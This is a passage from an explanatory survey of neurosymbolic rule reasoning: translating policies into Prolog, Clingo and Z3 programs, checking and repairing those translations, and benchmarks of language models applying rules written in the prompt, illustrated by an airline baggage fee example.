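The guarantee applies only when the solver finishes. Prolog can search forever on a rule that is perfectly sensible in English. Suppose a tax program contains the fact that Ann is married to Bob and the rule that marriage goes both ways:

```
married(ann, bob).
married(X, Y) :- married(Y, X).
```

If the query is whether Ann is married to Carl, Prolog finds no matching fact and applies the rule, which produces the query of whether Carl is married to Ann. Applying the rule again produces the original query, and the loop never ends. Under the ten-second limit that Jurayj and colleagues set in their tax experiments, this would count as an abstention. The manual chapter *Tabled execution (SLG resolution)* describes SWI-Prolog's remedy, *tabling*, which stores the answers to earlier queries so that Prolog does not repeat them. Tabling uses extra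 memory, and it works only if the translator turns it on.

Clingo handles the marriage rule correctly. Ann's marriage to Carl could be derived only from Carl's marriage to Ann, and vice versa, and Clingo rejects circular derivations. But it can still fail to finish. Given the fact `year(2026)` and the rule `year(Y+1) :- year(Y)`, the grounding stage would keep adding years forever.

Even finite programs can become too large after grounding. A company might flag any two employees who share a manager, so that they don't approve each other's expenses:

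```
conflict(A, B) :- manager(A, M), manager(B, M).
```

With 1,000 employees under one manager, grounding this line produces a million rules. A version about groups of three would produce a billion. Clingo limits this growth by substituting only values that could satisfy the conditions, which is why it requires every variable in a rule to appear in some condition without `not`. This requirement also catches one kind of translation error. If a model dropped the gold-member condition and wrote `free_first_bag(P) :- not basic_fare(P).`, Clingo would reject the program because nothing limits what `P` can be.

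First-order logic has a more basic limit. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that it is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every set of formulas, whether a conclusion follows. A good prover will eventually find a proof if one exists and it has enough time and memory. If no proof exists, it may search forever, so stopping at a time limit shows only that the prover hasn't found a proof.

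According to the guide from Microsoft, which develops Z3, the solver can always decide whether formulas without quantifiers are satisfiable together, provided they use the kinds of arithmetic and data it supports. When formulas have quantifiers, Z3 uses rules of thumb to choose specific cases to try, and it can miss the case it needs. Ge and de Moura, who developed a more thorough method, note that the usual approach can miss contradictions even in pure first-order logic. Z3 may also run forever if the formulas can be true only in a world with infinitely many objects. Suppose a policy states that everyone has a more senior colleague, that nobody is senior to themselves, and that anyone senior to your senior is also senior to you. No finite company can satisfy the policy as written because the chain of seniors would never end, though a human reader would assume that it exempts the chief executive.

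"Unknown" can mean that the premises leave the question open or that the solver gave up, and users cannot tell which if a system reports both the same way. This problem does not arise for much everyday material. The baggage case concerns one traveller and needs no quantifiers, and Z3 can also decide formulas that use only "for every", named individuals and predicates.

### Which language models write best

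Several studies have held the problems and the models fixed and changed only the formal language. Lam and colleagues paired four models with Z3, Prover9 and Pyke, a Python rule engine that works much like Prolog and that Logic-LM uses for if-then problems. Each prompt had one worked example. When a program failed to run, the researchers did not let the model repair it or guess. One of their tests was ProofWriter, a collection of generated puzzles with rules such as "If someone is green then they are white". This table shows accuracy on the open-world version, averaged over three sets of 200 puzzles:

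| | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 96% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 87% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91% | 63% | 37% |
| Command R+ | 87% | 57% | 52% |

The best language depended on the model. OpenAI's two models did best with Prover9, while Google's Gemini and Cohere's Command R+ did far better with Z3. But on FOLIO, Prover9 was ahead for all four models. With GPT-4o, Prover9 solved 66.5% of the problems, compared with 36% for Z3. Lam and colleagues could not use Pyke on FOLIO because Pyke has no built-in way to express "either one or the other, but not both".

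Programs in different languages also failed in different ways. On the ProofWriter puzzles in the table, 75% of GPT-4o's Z3 programs ran and 74% gave the right answer, so nearly every failure was a program that didn't run. Almost all its Pyke programs ran, but about a fifth of them gave wrong answers with no error message. A user who can pass failures on to a person may prefer the Z3 version despite its lower accuracy.

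These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and they were unstable even then. When Lam and colleagues reran SatLM's ProofWriter test with GPT-3.5, the execution rate fell from 99% to 20% because the model had started leaving out a bracket.

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, ran a larger comparison. They tested seven models, from about 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with eight styles of prompt. Two of their four languages were notations for first-order logic that both ended up in Prover9. One used the usual logical symbols, and the other used the plain-text format of NLTK, a Python library. The remaining two were Pyke and answer set programming with Clingo. The table shows average accuracy on ProofWriter and on PrOntoQA, a set of puzzles about made-up creatures:

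| | Logical symbols | NLTK format | Answer set programming | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 65% | 60% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 73% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama 8B | 52% | 55% | 7% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 84% | 78% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% with answer set programming, the highest | | | |

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with answer set programming, but only slightly above its 85% with logical symbols. It scored 80% with the NLTK format and 77% with Pyke. For any single model, most differences between languages were within the margin of error. Averaged over all models, first-order logic was clearly ahead of Pyke and probably ahead of answer set programming.

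Beiser and colleagues suggest that models write best in the languages they saw most in training. The typical errors differed by language. In Pyke, models left out line breaks, and in answer set programming, they confused the two kinds of negation and wrote `-not p1(wren)`, which Clingo does not accept.

The puzzles favoured first-order logic in one respect, because solving them does not depend on one rule overriding another, the way baggage rule 3 overrides rule 2. The study therefore provides little evidence about which language a model should use for a policy full of exceptions. On the other hand, the researchers left Clingo and Pyke out of the FOLIO tests because ordinary logic programs can hardly express those problems.

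The worked example in a prompt can affect accuracy more than the choice of formal language. *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), an earlier version of the work, varied the example shown to GPT-4o-mini. When the example used meaningless predicate names such as `p1`, the model's Clingo programs solved 42% of the PrOntoQA puzzles. With meaningful names, code formatting and comments quoting the original sentences, they solved 96%. The same changes raised accuracy in Pyke, another formal language, from 42% to 91%.

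### Choosing a language for each problem

If no formal language is best for every problem, a model could choose one for each. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a short description of what first-order logic, logic programming and satisfiability formulas are each good for, then had it choose one and translate the problem into it. The matching solver (Prover9, Pyke or Z3) then computed the answer.

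Accuracy varied widely between languages. On puzzles about putting objects in order, it was 90% with Z3 and 42% with first-order logic. On ProofWriter, it was 95.5% with first-order logic and 64% with Z3. On a mixture of 300 problems from three sets, letting GPT-4 choose the language gave 96%, compared with 80% for always using first-order logic and 71% for choosing at random. The abstract reports a 25% gain over first-order logic, but the results show a gain of 16 percentage points, and 25 is the gain over random choice.

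Most of this gain probably comes from recognising the type of puzzle. Using the best single language for each of the three sets would have given about 95% on average, almost as much as choosing a language for each problem. A company with one kind of policy could therefore choose a language once and use it throughout.

Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, tested the idea on five sets of problems, including one on matching patients to clinical trials. They added a fourth solver, MiniZinc, for puzzles about arranging things under constraints. GPT-4o picked the expected solver 98% of the time and got 92% of the mixed problems right, compared with 29% when solvers were assigned at random. On FOLIO, however, it did better without a solver, scoring 76% when it answered directly with a hint about the type of reasoning and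 69% with Prover9.

The models were much better at choosing the right solver than at writing programs for it. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose correctly slightly more often than GPT-4o but solved only 73% of the mixed problems. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, chose correctly 98% of the time but solved only 13% of the problems, mostly because its programs did not follow the solver's syntax. After the researchers trained it on about 5,000 translations by GPT-4o, it solved 50%.

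## Checking and repairing a translation

A model that picks the right solver can still write the wrong program for it, and the solver reports only some of the mistakes. Suppose a model translates the baggage policy but leaves out the exception for Basic fares. The facts and the other rules stay as they were, and the line for the free bag becomes:

```
free_first_bag(P) :- gold_member(P).
```

Clingo returns `fee(traveller,100)` without a warning, although the correct fee is $140. The program obeys Clingo's grammar, `P` can stand only for gold members, and there is exactly one answer set. Another airline might have this policy. Clingo prints no warning because its error messages concern only the rules of its own language, and it never receives the airline's policy.

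A check can find the lost exception only by using information from outside the program, such as a second translation or a case whose correct fee someone already knows.

### Sending error messages back to the model

When a program fails to run, Logic-LM prompts the model again with the faulty program, the solver's error message and a few examples of common errors and their corrections. It repeats this until the program runs or the revisions reach a set limit. Each round requires one extra model call.

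Pan and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five sets of problems, and the execution rate rose by an average of 5 percentage points. Most of the gain came on FOLIO and on AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from the American law school admission test:

| | Execution rate, before and after | Execution accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on FOLIO | 66.7% → 84.3% | 61.8% → 64.3% |
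| GPT-4 on FOLIO | 79.9% → 85.8% | 80.4% → 79.9% |
| GPT-3.5 on AR-LSAT | 11.3% → 21.8% | 57.7% → 60.3% |
| GPT-4 on AR-LSAT | 32.6% → 39.8% | 60.0% → 58.8% |

Revision got more programs to run, but they were right about as often as before. Only about half of the additional AR-LSAT programs that GPT-4 got to run gave the right answer. On FOLIO, the execution rate kept rising over three rounds of revision while accuracy levelled off. Pan and colleagues explain that error messages help a model turn an invalid program into a valid one, which may still misrepresent the problem. The $100 baggage program would never start the revision loop because it produces no error message.

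For some problems, the solver's output can reveal errors other than syntax errors. A logic grid puzzle should have exactly one solution, so a program that yields none or several must be wrong, and the model can revise it. This check would not catch a missing exception in the baggage program, which yields one fee with or without it.

### Comparing several translations

A model may make a mistake in one translation and not in another, so LINC takes the most common answer from ten translations. This requires nine extra calls if each call produces one translation. If seven of ten baggage programs keep the exception, the vote gives $140, but if most of them omit it, the vote gives $100.

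Voting on answers also hides differences between programs that happen to agree on one case. In *Divide and Translate*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024) had a solver compare the formulas themselves. They had noticed that GPT-4o translated simple sentences well and complicated ones badly. Given "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days, and on no other days", it translated the first half correctly. The solver also accepted its formula for the second half, even though that formula was true in every situation and so ruled nothing out.

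Their system, CLOVER, has the model translate each sentence in stages:

1. The model splits the sentence into a simple core and the parts that modify it, often in more than one way.
2. It adds the parts back to the core until it has the full sentence again.
3. It translates these growing sentences in order, and the last formula is the translation.

For "Gold members check their first bag free unless they have a Basic fare", the core would be "Gold members check their first bag free", and the exception would follow in a separate step.

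A sentence can be split in several ways, so this produces several candidate formulas. Z3 tests which of them are logically equivalent, and CLOVER can take one from the largest equivalent group. But the model sometimes repeated an error, and then the largest group was wrong. CLOVER therefore has a second method, in which Z3 finds a concrete situation that one candidate allows and another forbids. For the baggage rule, this could be a gold member with a Basic fare who gets a free bag. The model judges whether the original sentence allows that situation, and CLOVER drops the candidate that conflicts with the judgement. This could catch the lost exception only if at least one candidate had kept it, because otherwise Z3 would find no such situation to show the model.

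Ryu and colleagues measured what each part contributed on AR-LSAT and on ZebraLogic, a set of large grid puzzles:

| Method, with GPT-4o | AR-LSAT | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| One direct translation per sentence | 53.3% | 45.4% |
| Five direct translations, largest group | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Translation in stages, random candidate | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Translation in stages, largest group | 61.9% | 74.2% |
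| Translation in stages, Z3's test situations | 62.8% | 75.4% |

On AR-LSAT, voting and staged translation each added less than two points alone but almost nine together, probably because voting needs a good share of correct candidates. Z3's test situations added only about one more point. Most of the remaining errors came from other steps, including the one in which the model lists the predicates and sentences before translating.

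Each sentence needs one model call to split it, two more for each way of splitting it, and up to two for each comparison of candidates. A policy of ten sentences could need dozens of calls, while Logic-LM makes one.

### Translating the formula back into English

A *round-trip check* tests for errors by translating in both directions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a check in which a model first turns a rule into a formula. A second call, which does not include the original text, turns the formula back into English. A third call turns that English into another formula, and Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The check adds two model calls and does not require a correct formula for comparison.

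If the formulas differ, the model looks at all four texts and names the first step that went wrong. It then redoes that step and the ones after it, for up to three rounds. The researchers tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, with a fixed list of predicates for each. They compared it with starting the whole process again whenever a check failed. The table shows the share of rules that ended with two equivalent formulas:

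| | No repair | Start again | Repair the faulty step | Same, with Claude finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, traffic | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, wildlife | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2, traffic | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.2, wildlife | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was bad at finding the fault. It located the fault in the first step in 83% of rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, so it kept redoing every step. Much of this came from an instruction in the prompt to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, the share on the traffic rules fell from 84% to 9%. A repair took 7 to 10 calls when Claude did all the work, and 15 to 26 when GPT-5.2 did.

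These gains overstate the improvement in the translations. Claude placed about three quarters of the traffic faults in the second or third step. Repairing those steps fixes the check but does not change the first formula, which is the one a user would run.

A small human evaluation supports the same conclusion. One of the researchers compared 25 rules with Claude's formulas for them, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful to the rule, but so were 8 of the 11 that failed. The other four formulas each had one detail wrong. Most failures in this sample were therefore false alarms, though one reader and 25 rules are too few to establish how often that happens in general.

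The check also misses the lost exception. A model would translate `free_first_bag(P) :- gold_member(P).` into English as "Gold members check their first bag free", then translate that sentence back into the same rule. The two formulas match, so the program passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect any condition dropped in the first step. Some rules that kept their exceptions never passed, because the English version restated the exception as a positive rule and the next formula then meant the opposite.

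One remedy is to compare the new English text with the original. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) does this with a score for how many words the two texts share, giving more weight to rarer words. It uses GPT-4o-mini to turn requirements into logic without quantifiers, makes one extra call to turn the formula back into English, and accepts the formula if the score is at least 75 out of 100. This might catch the lost exception, because "Basic" would appear only in the original text. But a missing "not" would barely change the score, and a good paraphrase could fail.

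On 2,100 problems, the score tracked the quality of the formulas. Of those that scored 90 or more, 98.3% were equivalent to the reference formula, compared with 54.1% of those below 70. But the filter did not improve the final answers, which state whether all the requirements can hold at once. The system got 94.2% right on the 67.7% of problems that the filter kept, and 94.5% right without the filter. One reason may be that there are only two possible answers, so a wrong formula often gives the right one. Liu and colleagues say that their score does not test whether the formula and the text mean the same thing.

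### Checking a formula against a grammar

All these checks depend on a language model's reading of the text. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-written grammar of English instead. Its software parses the sentence, lists the readings that the grammar allows and turns each one into a formula by fixed rules. For "Every student saw a teacher", it produces one formula in which each student may have seen a different teacher and another in which they all saw the same one. Z3 then compares the language model's formula with each of these formulas.

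If a reading matches the formula, the software certifies the formula. It rejects a formula only when it has searched every reading it can handle and found no match. Otherwise it abstains. The check itself makes no model calls.

To test it, Clark and Katz took correct formulas and changed one thing in each, for example by deleting a condition, reversing an "if" or removing a "not". They ran the same test on small language models, which either judged the formula directly or made a round trip. The table gives results for ProofWriter and for LongFaithCheck, a new set of longer sentences:

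| | ProofWriter: correct formulas accepted | ProofWriter: altered formulas rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct formulas accepted | LongFaithCheck: altered formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Round trip with small models | 90.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 98.8% |

On ProofWriter, the round-trip check accepted 78% of the altered formulas, which is expected because it mostly tests whether a model can describe a formula and write it again. On the longer sentences, it rejected nearly all formulas, including the correct ones. Larger models would probably do better, but the method itself makes the check miss dropped conditions.

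FOL-Proof achieves its reliability by abstaining on some translations. On ProofWriter, it certified only 77.8% of the reference translations and abstained on the rest. Clark and Katz also used it as a filter, so that a solver answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every formula involved. Every answer was then correct on all three sets of problems, but the system answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 70.2% in RuleTaker and 56.7% in PrOntoQA. Using certified formulas where they existed and unchecked ones elsewhere gave more correct answers overall (79.0%, 92.8% and 87.4%, respectively), but also some wrong ones.

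The software also helped with repair. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and allowed three attempts at each. A model that was told only to try again produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases. With a short description of the error, it succeeded in 22.8%. When the prompt included the closest formulas from the grammar, it succeeded in 62.6%, although it then mostly had to copy an answer.

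FOL-Proof could not handle the baggage policy as written. It covers a limited part of English, checks one sentence at a time and has no arithmetic. "Rule 2 does not apply to Basic fares" is about another rule, so it can't be translated on its own into a formula about bags. If someone rewrote rules 2 and 3 as a single sentence that the grammar could parse, the check could reject a formula that left out the exception for Basic fares.

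Where no such grammar applies, a system can still avoid relying on a doubtful formula. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model judge each translation and keep the original English when it is unsure. The model then reasons over the mixture of formulas and sentences itself, because no solver could run it.

### Training the translator with a solver

A solver can also help train the translator. Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming*, used Clingo to select training examples from puzzles with known solutions. A model translated each puzzle clue by clue and wrote five versions of every step. After each step, Clingo ran the unfinished program. The researchers kept a version only if the program ran without errors or warnings and the correct solution was still among its answer sets. This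 test works because, in answer set programming, adding a constraint can only remove solutions. If a translated clue removes the correct solution, the translation is wrong.

This gave about 1,500 training examples from Llama 3.3 70B without any human labelling. Training on them raised that model's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 31.1% to 55.4%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the larger model's examples and some additional ones raised its accuracy from 0% to 21.6%. On harder puzzles, the 70B model improved only from 8.0% to 16.8%. Careful prompting helped as much as training. With six prompts designed for these puzzles, the untrained 70B model reached 56.8% and the trained one 78.4%.

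The selection catches clues that the model translated too strictly but misses those translated too loosely. A line that rules out nothing always keeps the correct solution, so it can end up in the training data. Schrader and colleagues accept that some of the examples they kept may be wrong.

They also used Clingo while the trained model solved new puzzles. The model wrote five versions of each step, and the system kept the one that left the fewest solutions, but at least one. If every version failed, the model wrote ten more or went back to an earlier clue. This raised the 70B model's accuracy from 55.4% to 66.8%, but the model generated at least five times as much text. The bias here is in the opposite direction, toward rules that are too strict. If a clue puts the beagle's walk before the poodle's and the model writes "one hour before", the system can keep that version because it leaves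 fewer solutions.

Neither use would catch the missing baggage exception without knowing the correct fee, because the two versions of the program each have one answer set. At training time, an airline could supply past cases with correct fees, but some would have to involve gold members with Basic fares.

### Human review

A person can use the same kind of test on a finished program. Combining gold and ordinary members, Basic and other fares, and light and heavy bags gives eight cases. The program without the exception charges the wrong fee only in the two cases with a gold member on a Basic fare. Someone who knows the policy can work out the eight fees without reading any Clingo code, and the test needs no extra model calls.

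Reviewers can also catch errors in what the predicates mean, which Z3 cannot detect. If a model misclassifies military fares as Basic, the program will still pass every logical test, but a ticket agent would notice the mistake.

Reviewing a long statute this way is much harder. Amrollahi and colleagues needed close to 200 predicates for a domain and consider checking such formulas by hand impractical at scale. They still advise having an expert in formal methods independently review formulas, even those that passed their check, before any safety-critical use. That expert may not know the law, and a lawyer may not be able to read formulas, so agreeing on test cases is probably the best way for them to check a translation together.

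### When the text itself is ambiguous

The rule "The first checked bag costs $40" does not specify whether a traveller on a return trip pays once or in each direction. A program for either reading is faithful to the text, so comparing the program with the text more closely can't settle which reading the airline meant.

Ambiguity is common outside airline policies too. Clark and Katz cite reviews of translation datasets in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading. FOL-Proof certifies a formula that matches at least one reading, which accounts for all its wrong acceptances on model translations in LongFaithCheck and PrOntoQA. Some of those readings were natural, but others were grammatical and unlikely, such as taking "Some student did not pass" to mean that no student passed. Clark and Katz concede that speakers would not ordinarily mean this.

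Agreement between translations does not show that they are correct, because a model may choose the same reading every time. Disagreement is more informative, since it can reveal that a rule is unclear. If six of ten programs charge $40 for the return trip and four charge $80, a majority vote selects $40, when someone should have asked the airline which charge is correct.

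## Applying rules written in the prompt

A policy can also stay in English, with no translation to write or check. The model then writes its reasoning one word or part of a word at a time, and each new word depends on the policy, the case and everything the model has written so far. Once it has written "the fare is Basic", later steps can build on that statement.

*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) breaks rule application into three operations. The model finds a rule whose conditions match the known facts, draws the conclusion, and adds it to those facts. It repeats this until it can answer. Unlike a solver, a language model has only learned to imitate these operations, so it can leave one out and still produce a fluent answer.

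### A correct run and a faulty one

In a correct run on the baggage case, the model notices the Basic fare, lets rule 3 cancel rule 2 and reaches $140. A model that stops at the gold-member rule might write:

1. The traveller is a gold member.
2. Under rule 2, gold members check the first bag free, so the bag costs $0.
3. 24 kilograms is 52.9 pounds. This is over 50, so rule 4 adds $100.
4. The total is $100.

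The faulty run quotes rule 2 accurately and gets the arithmetic right. It has no line about the fare, and a missing line is hard to notice.

This mistake is easy to make here because the agent's question shares the words "gold member" with rule 2 but doesn't contain the word "Basic" from rule 3. The model has to work out that the cheapest ticket is a Basic fare before rule 3 looks relevant. Rule 2 also doesn't mention that there is an exception. In the Clingo program, the line for the free bag includes `not basic_fare(P)`, so Clingo cannot apply the rule without testing the fare. An airline that keeps its rules in a prompt could get some of the same protection by merging the two sentences into "Gold members check it free unless they have a Basic fare."

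### Where plain language helps

A model that reads the rules in English can use knowledge that the rules don't state. For example, it converts kilograms into pounds even though the policy doesn't explain how. It also wouldn't need to be told that Harry, the reader of *Walden*, is a person, which was the fact missing from LINC's formulas.

Using background knowledge causes trouble when a question must be answered from the stated premises alone. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in a logic problem about the tennis player Djokovic, chain of thought relied on his being famous and an athlete, although the problem stated neither.

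Plain language also suits vague rules. Nair and colleagues had four models judge 300 workplace situations against a human resources policy with rules such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol." Models that read the policy and answered directly were right 95% to 96% of the time. They did about as well when they extracted facts for a solver, because they had to make the judgement either way.

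Rules in the prompt need no fixed vocabulary. Suppose the agent adds that the bag contains a folding wheelchair. A system that extracts only membership, fare and weight will drop this detail and charge $140. A model that reads the whole question can reply that the policy does not mention mobility aids and that someone should check.

Changing a rule is easy too. If the airline raises the weight limit to 70 pounds for gold members, someone adds a sentence to the prompt, while the two surcharge lines in the Clingo program would have to become four. But the new sentence may also change the model's answers to unrelated questions, and the only way to find out is to test them again.

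### RuleArena

Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *RULEARENA*, tested how well models apply real rules from a prompt. They collected 95 rules in three domains:

- **Airline fees:** 10 rules from American Airlines on the cost of checked bags.
- **Basketball transactions:** 54 rules from the National Basketball Association (NBA) on signing and trading players.
- **Income tax:** 31 rules from US tax forms and their instructions.

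A single rule could be a whole table of fees, and the rules for one domain could fill 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The 816 problems came in three levels of difficulty. Harder ones had more bags, more teams and deals, or more tax forms. The table shows the share of correct final answers when the prompt included one worked example:

| | Airline, easiest → hardest | NBA, easiest → hardest | Tax, easiest → hardest |
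|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% → 5% | 40% → 20% | 57% → 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% → 11% | 58% → 26% | 64% → 0% |
| o1-preview | 63% → 46% | 58% → 20% | 68% → 24% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, did best on most of the problems. The worked example helped the other models a great deal. Without it, GPT-4o solved 2% of the easiest airline problems.

Zhou and colleagues also counted the rules that each reply used. On the hardest tax problems, GPT-4o applied 89% of the necessary rules and got 98% of those applications right, yet it solved none of the 100 problems. At that rate, it would leave out about three rules on a tax return that needs 30, and one omission usually makes the total wrong.

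The rules models missed most often were mainly those that apply only under certain conditions, such as the fee for an oversized bag. American Airlines charges the higher of the oversize and overweight fees, not both. For a 98-pound bag that was also slightly too large, one model added the $200 and $30 fees and charged $230 instead of $200. The same kind of omission would leave baggage rule 3 unapplied.

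Models can confuse similar rules. NBA teams may sign players under several salary exceptions with similar names. In one problem, a team was below the league's salary cap and so qualified for an exception that limited the first-year salary to about $8.0 million. The model instead used a similar exception with a limit of about $12.8 million. On average, only about half of the rules that models applied in the NBA problems were relevant, while they applied no irrelevant rules in the airline and tax problems.

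One remedy is to state when each rule applies. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports a test in which models had to match patients to scenarios in a clinical guideline. Adding the guideline's entry conditions to the prompt raised agreement with the reference answers from 38.3% to 59.5%. Chain of thought, worked examples and voting over several answers did not consistently raise it further, and a fixed rule program reached 79.9%.

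**Arithmetic.** One model calculated 24% of $146,144 as $35,094.56 instead of $35,074.56, and this one-digit error made the tax wrong. Models made more mistakes on rules that combine several earlier results than on rules that need one operation.

To see how much of the problem came from such slips, Zhou and colleagues had three models write a Python program for each airline problem and took the program's output as the answer. Python then did all the arithmetic and logic without error:

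| | Easiest airline problems | Middle level |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% → 34% | 7% → 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19% → 42% | 10% → 26% |
| GPT-4o | 32% → 44% | 16% → 33% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but the models still failed most of the problems. Python calculates whatever the program specifies, and a model can leave a rule out of a program as easily as out of a chain of thought.

### Newer models and a faulty answer key

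These scores are out of date. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, gave the 300 tax problems to three newer models, again without tools. Gemma 4 31B matched the benchmark's answer on 195 problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 209 and GPT-6 Luna on 241. o1-preview had matched 119 without a worked example.

Xiao and Cai also found a mistake in the program that computes the benchmark's tax answers. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer subtracts credits from tax, with the instruction "If zero or less, enter -0-". The people who encoded the form left out this condition, and models often skip conditional instructions too. In one case the program carried forward −$1,090 instead of zero and calculated a $387 refund for a taxpayer who owed $703.

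Correcting the line changed 27 of the 300 answers and raised the three scores to 220, 224 and 261. Of the 61 replies that the corrected key newly accepted, 48 had explicitly applied the instruction. The older models' tax scores were probably a little too low for the same reason. However, 13 of the 27 changed answers are among the 100 hardest problems, so the correction could add at most 13 points on those problems.

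The airline problems have a different weakness. The supplied rules do not make clear which of a passenger's bags get the free extra weight allowance. Xiao and Cai describe a first-class passenger whose total is $1,019 or $949 depending on which bags get it, and the benchmark accepts only the lower figure. A model that applies the allowance to other bags has not necessarily broken any rule.

### Order, wording and the number of rules

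A model that reads rules from a prompt may answer differently when the agent rephrases a question, whereas a solver gives the same answer as long as the facts extracted from the question are the same. Nair and colleagues rewrote each RuleArena question in six ways, for example by making it wordier, adding a distraction or giving it a frustrated tone. When OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered directly, its accuracy on the airline questions fell from 38% to 27%. With a worked example in the prompt, it fell from 37% to 17%. Accuracy on the workplace questions hardly changed.

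However, those models wrote out very little reasoning. Their direct replies to the airline questions averaged 63 tokens, too few to work through the fees for several bags, so the test is better evidence about quick answers than about a full chain of thought.

The order of the rules can also matter. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, models had to write a text that included up to 20 required words. GPT-4 was more likely to include words from early in the list, while the small Llama 3 model was more likely to include later ones. In another, models broke late instructions much more often than early ones when the list had 150 to 200 items. Position made little difference when there were only a few instructions, so an airline with four rules probably need not worry about their order.

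Irrelevant rules also reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues added tax forms filled entirely with zeros to the easiest tax problems, which left the correct answers unchanged. Accuracy dropped sharply for every model they tried. It dropped only slightly when they added the same amount of meaningless text instead, so the sharp drop came mainly from the extra rules rather than the longer prompt.

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of the number of rules on more recent models. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as using or avoiding a particular word. A program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that obeyed all of them:

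| | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable, because every extra rule is another chance to fail. Claude Sonnet 5 also followed each rule less reliably as the list grew. If it failed each rule independently, its scores would imply a failure rate of about 1.4% per rule with 20 rules and 3.5% with 40. Presenting the rules as a list, a table or prose made no consistent difference across models.

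Eliav's rules all apply to every essay, whereas most rules in a policy are irrelevant to any given case. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to applying a policy. It put 200 rules in the prompt, drawn from sources such as contracts and government reports and made more complicated with extra conditions and exceptions. Each of the 96 cases depended on five of the rules. A second model scored each answer out of 100 for its reasoning and conclusion. Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest (53.8) when the five rules came from one kind of source, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest (50.3) when they came from several kinds.

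Three of the models were also tested with fewer rules. MiniMax-M2.7 cited 85% of the relevant rules when the prompt contained only those five and 59% when it contained all 200, and its score fell from 40.5 to 25.4. Its score was low even with five rules, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. The 11 models averaged 68 on cases whose longest chain had two steps, 40 with three steps and 31 with four. Models applied rules with exceptions correctly less often than any other type.

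Yu and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could and set it low for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models would probably do better with more reasoning, so the scores are a poor guide to the best that prompting can achieve. The drop in scores as rules are added is harder to dismiss, because it appears within the same model and settings.

When there are too many rules to fit in a prompt, a model can look them up as it reasons. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, trained models to search a store of made-up rules before each reasoning step, because the rule needed for the second step often depends on the result of the first. Average accuracy rose by up to 19 points. With 10,000 rules in the store, the top-ranked rule was a correct one more than 85% of the time.

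### Formal notation without a solver

Some researchers have tried to get the rigor of logical reasoning without using a solver. In these model-as-solver methods, the model writes formulas or program-like steps and then works out the result itself. A misplaced bracket cannot stop the run, because no software has to parse the text.

*Symbolic Chain-of-Thought*, which Jundong Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has one model act in turn as translator, planner, solver and verifier, with a separate prompt for each role. The model rewrites the premises in formal notation, breaks the problem into steps, carries out the steps and checks the work. According to the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the method with GPT-4 scored 82.5% on ProofWriter, 83.3% on FOLIO, 99.6% on PrOntoQA and 93% on puzzles about putting objects in order. Plain chain of thought with the same model scored 67.4%, 67.7%,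 91% and 73.3%, respectively. Logic-LM, which uses a real solver, also scored lower than Symbolic Chain-of-Thought on all four sets.

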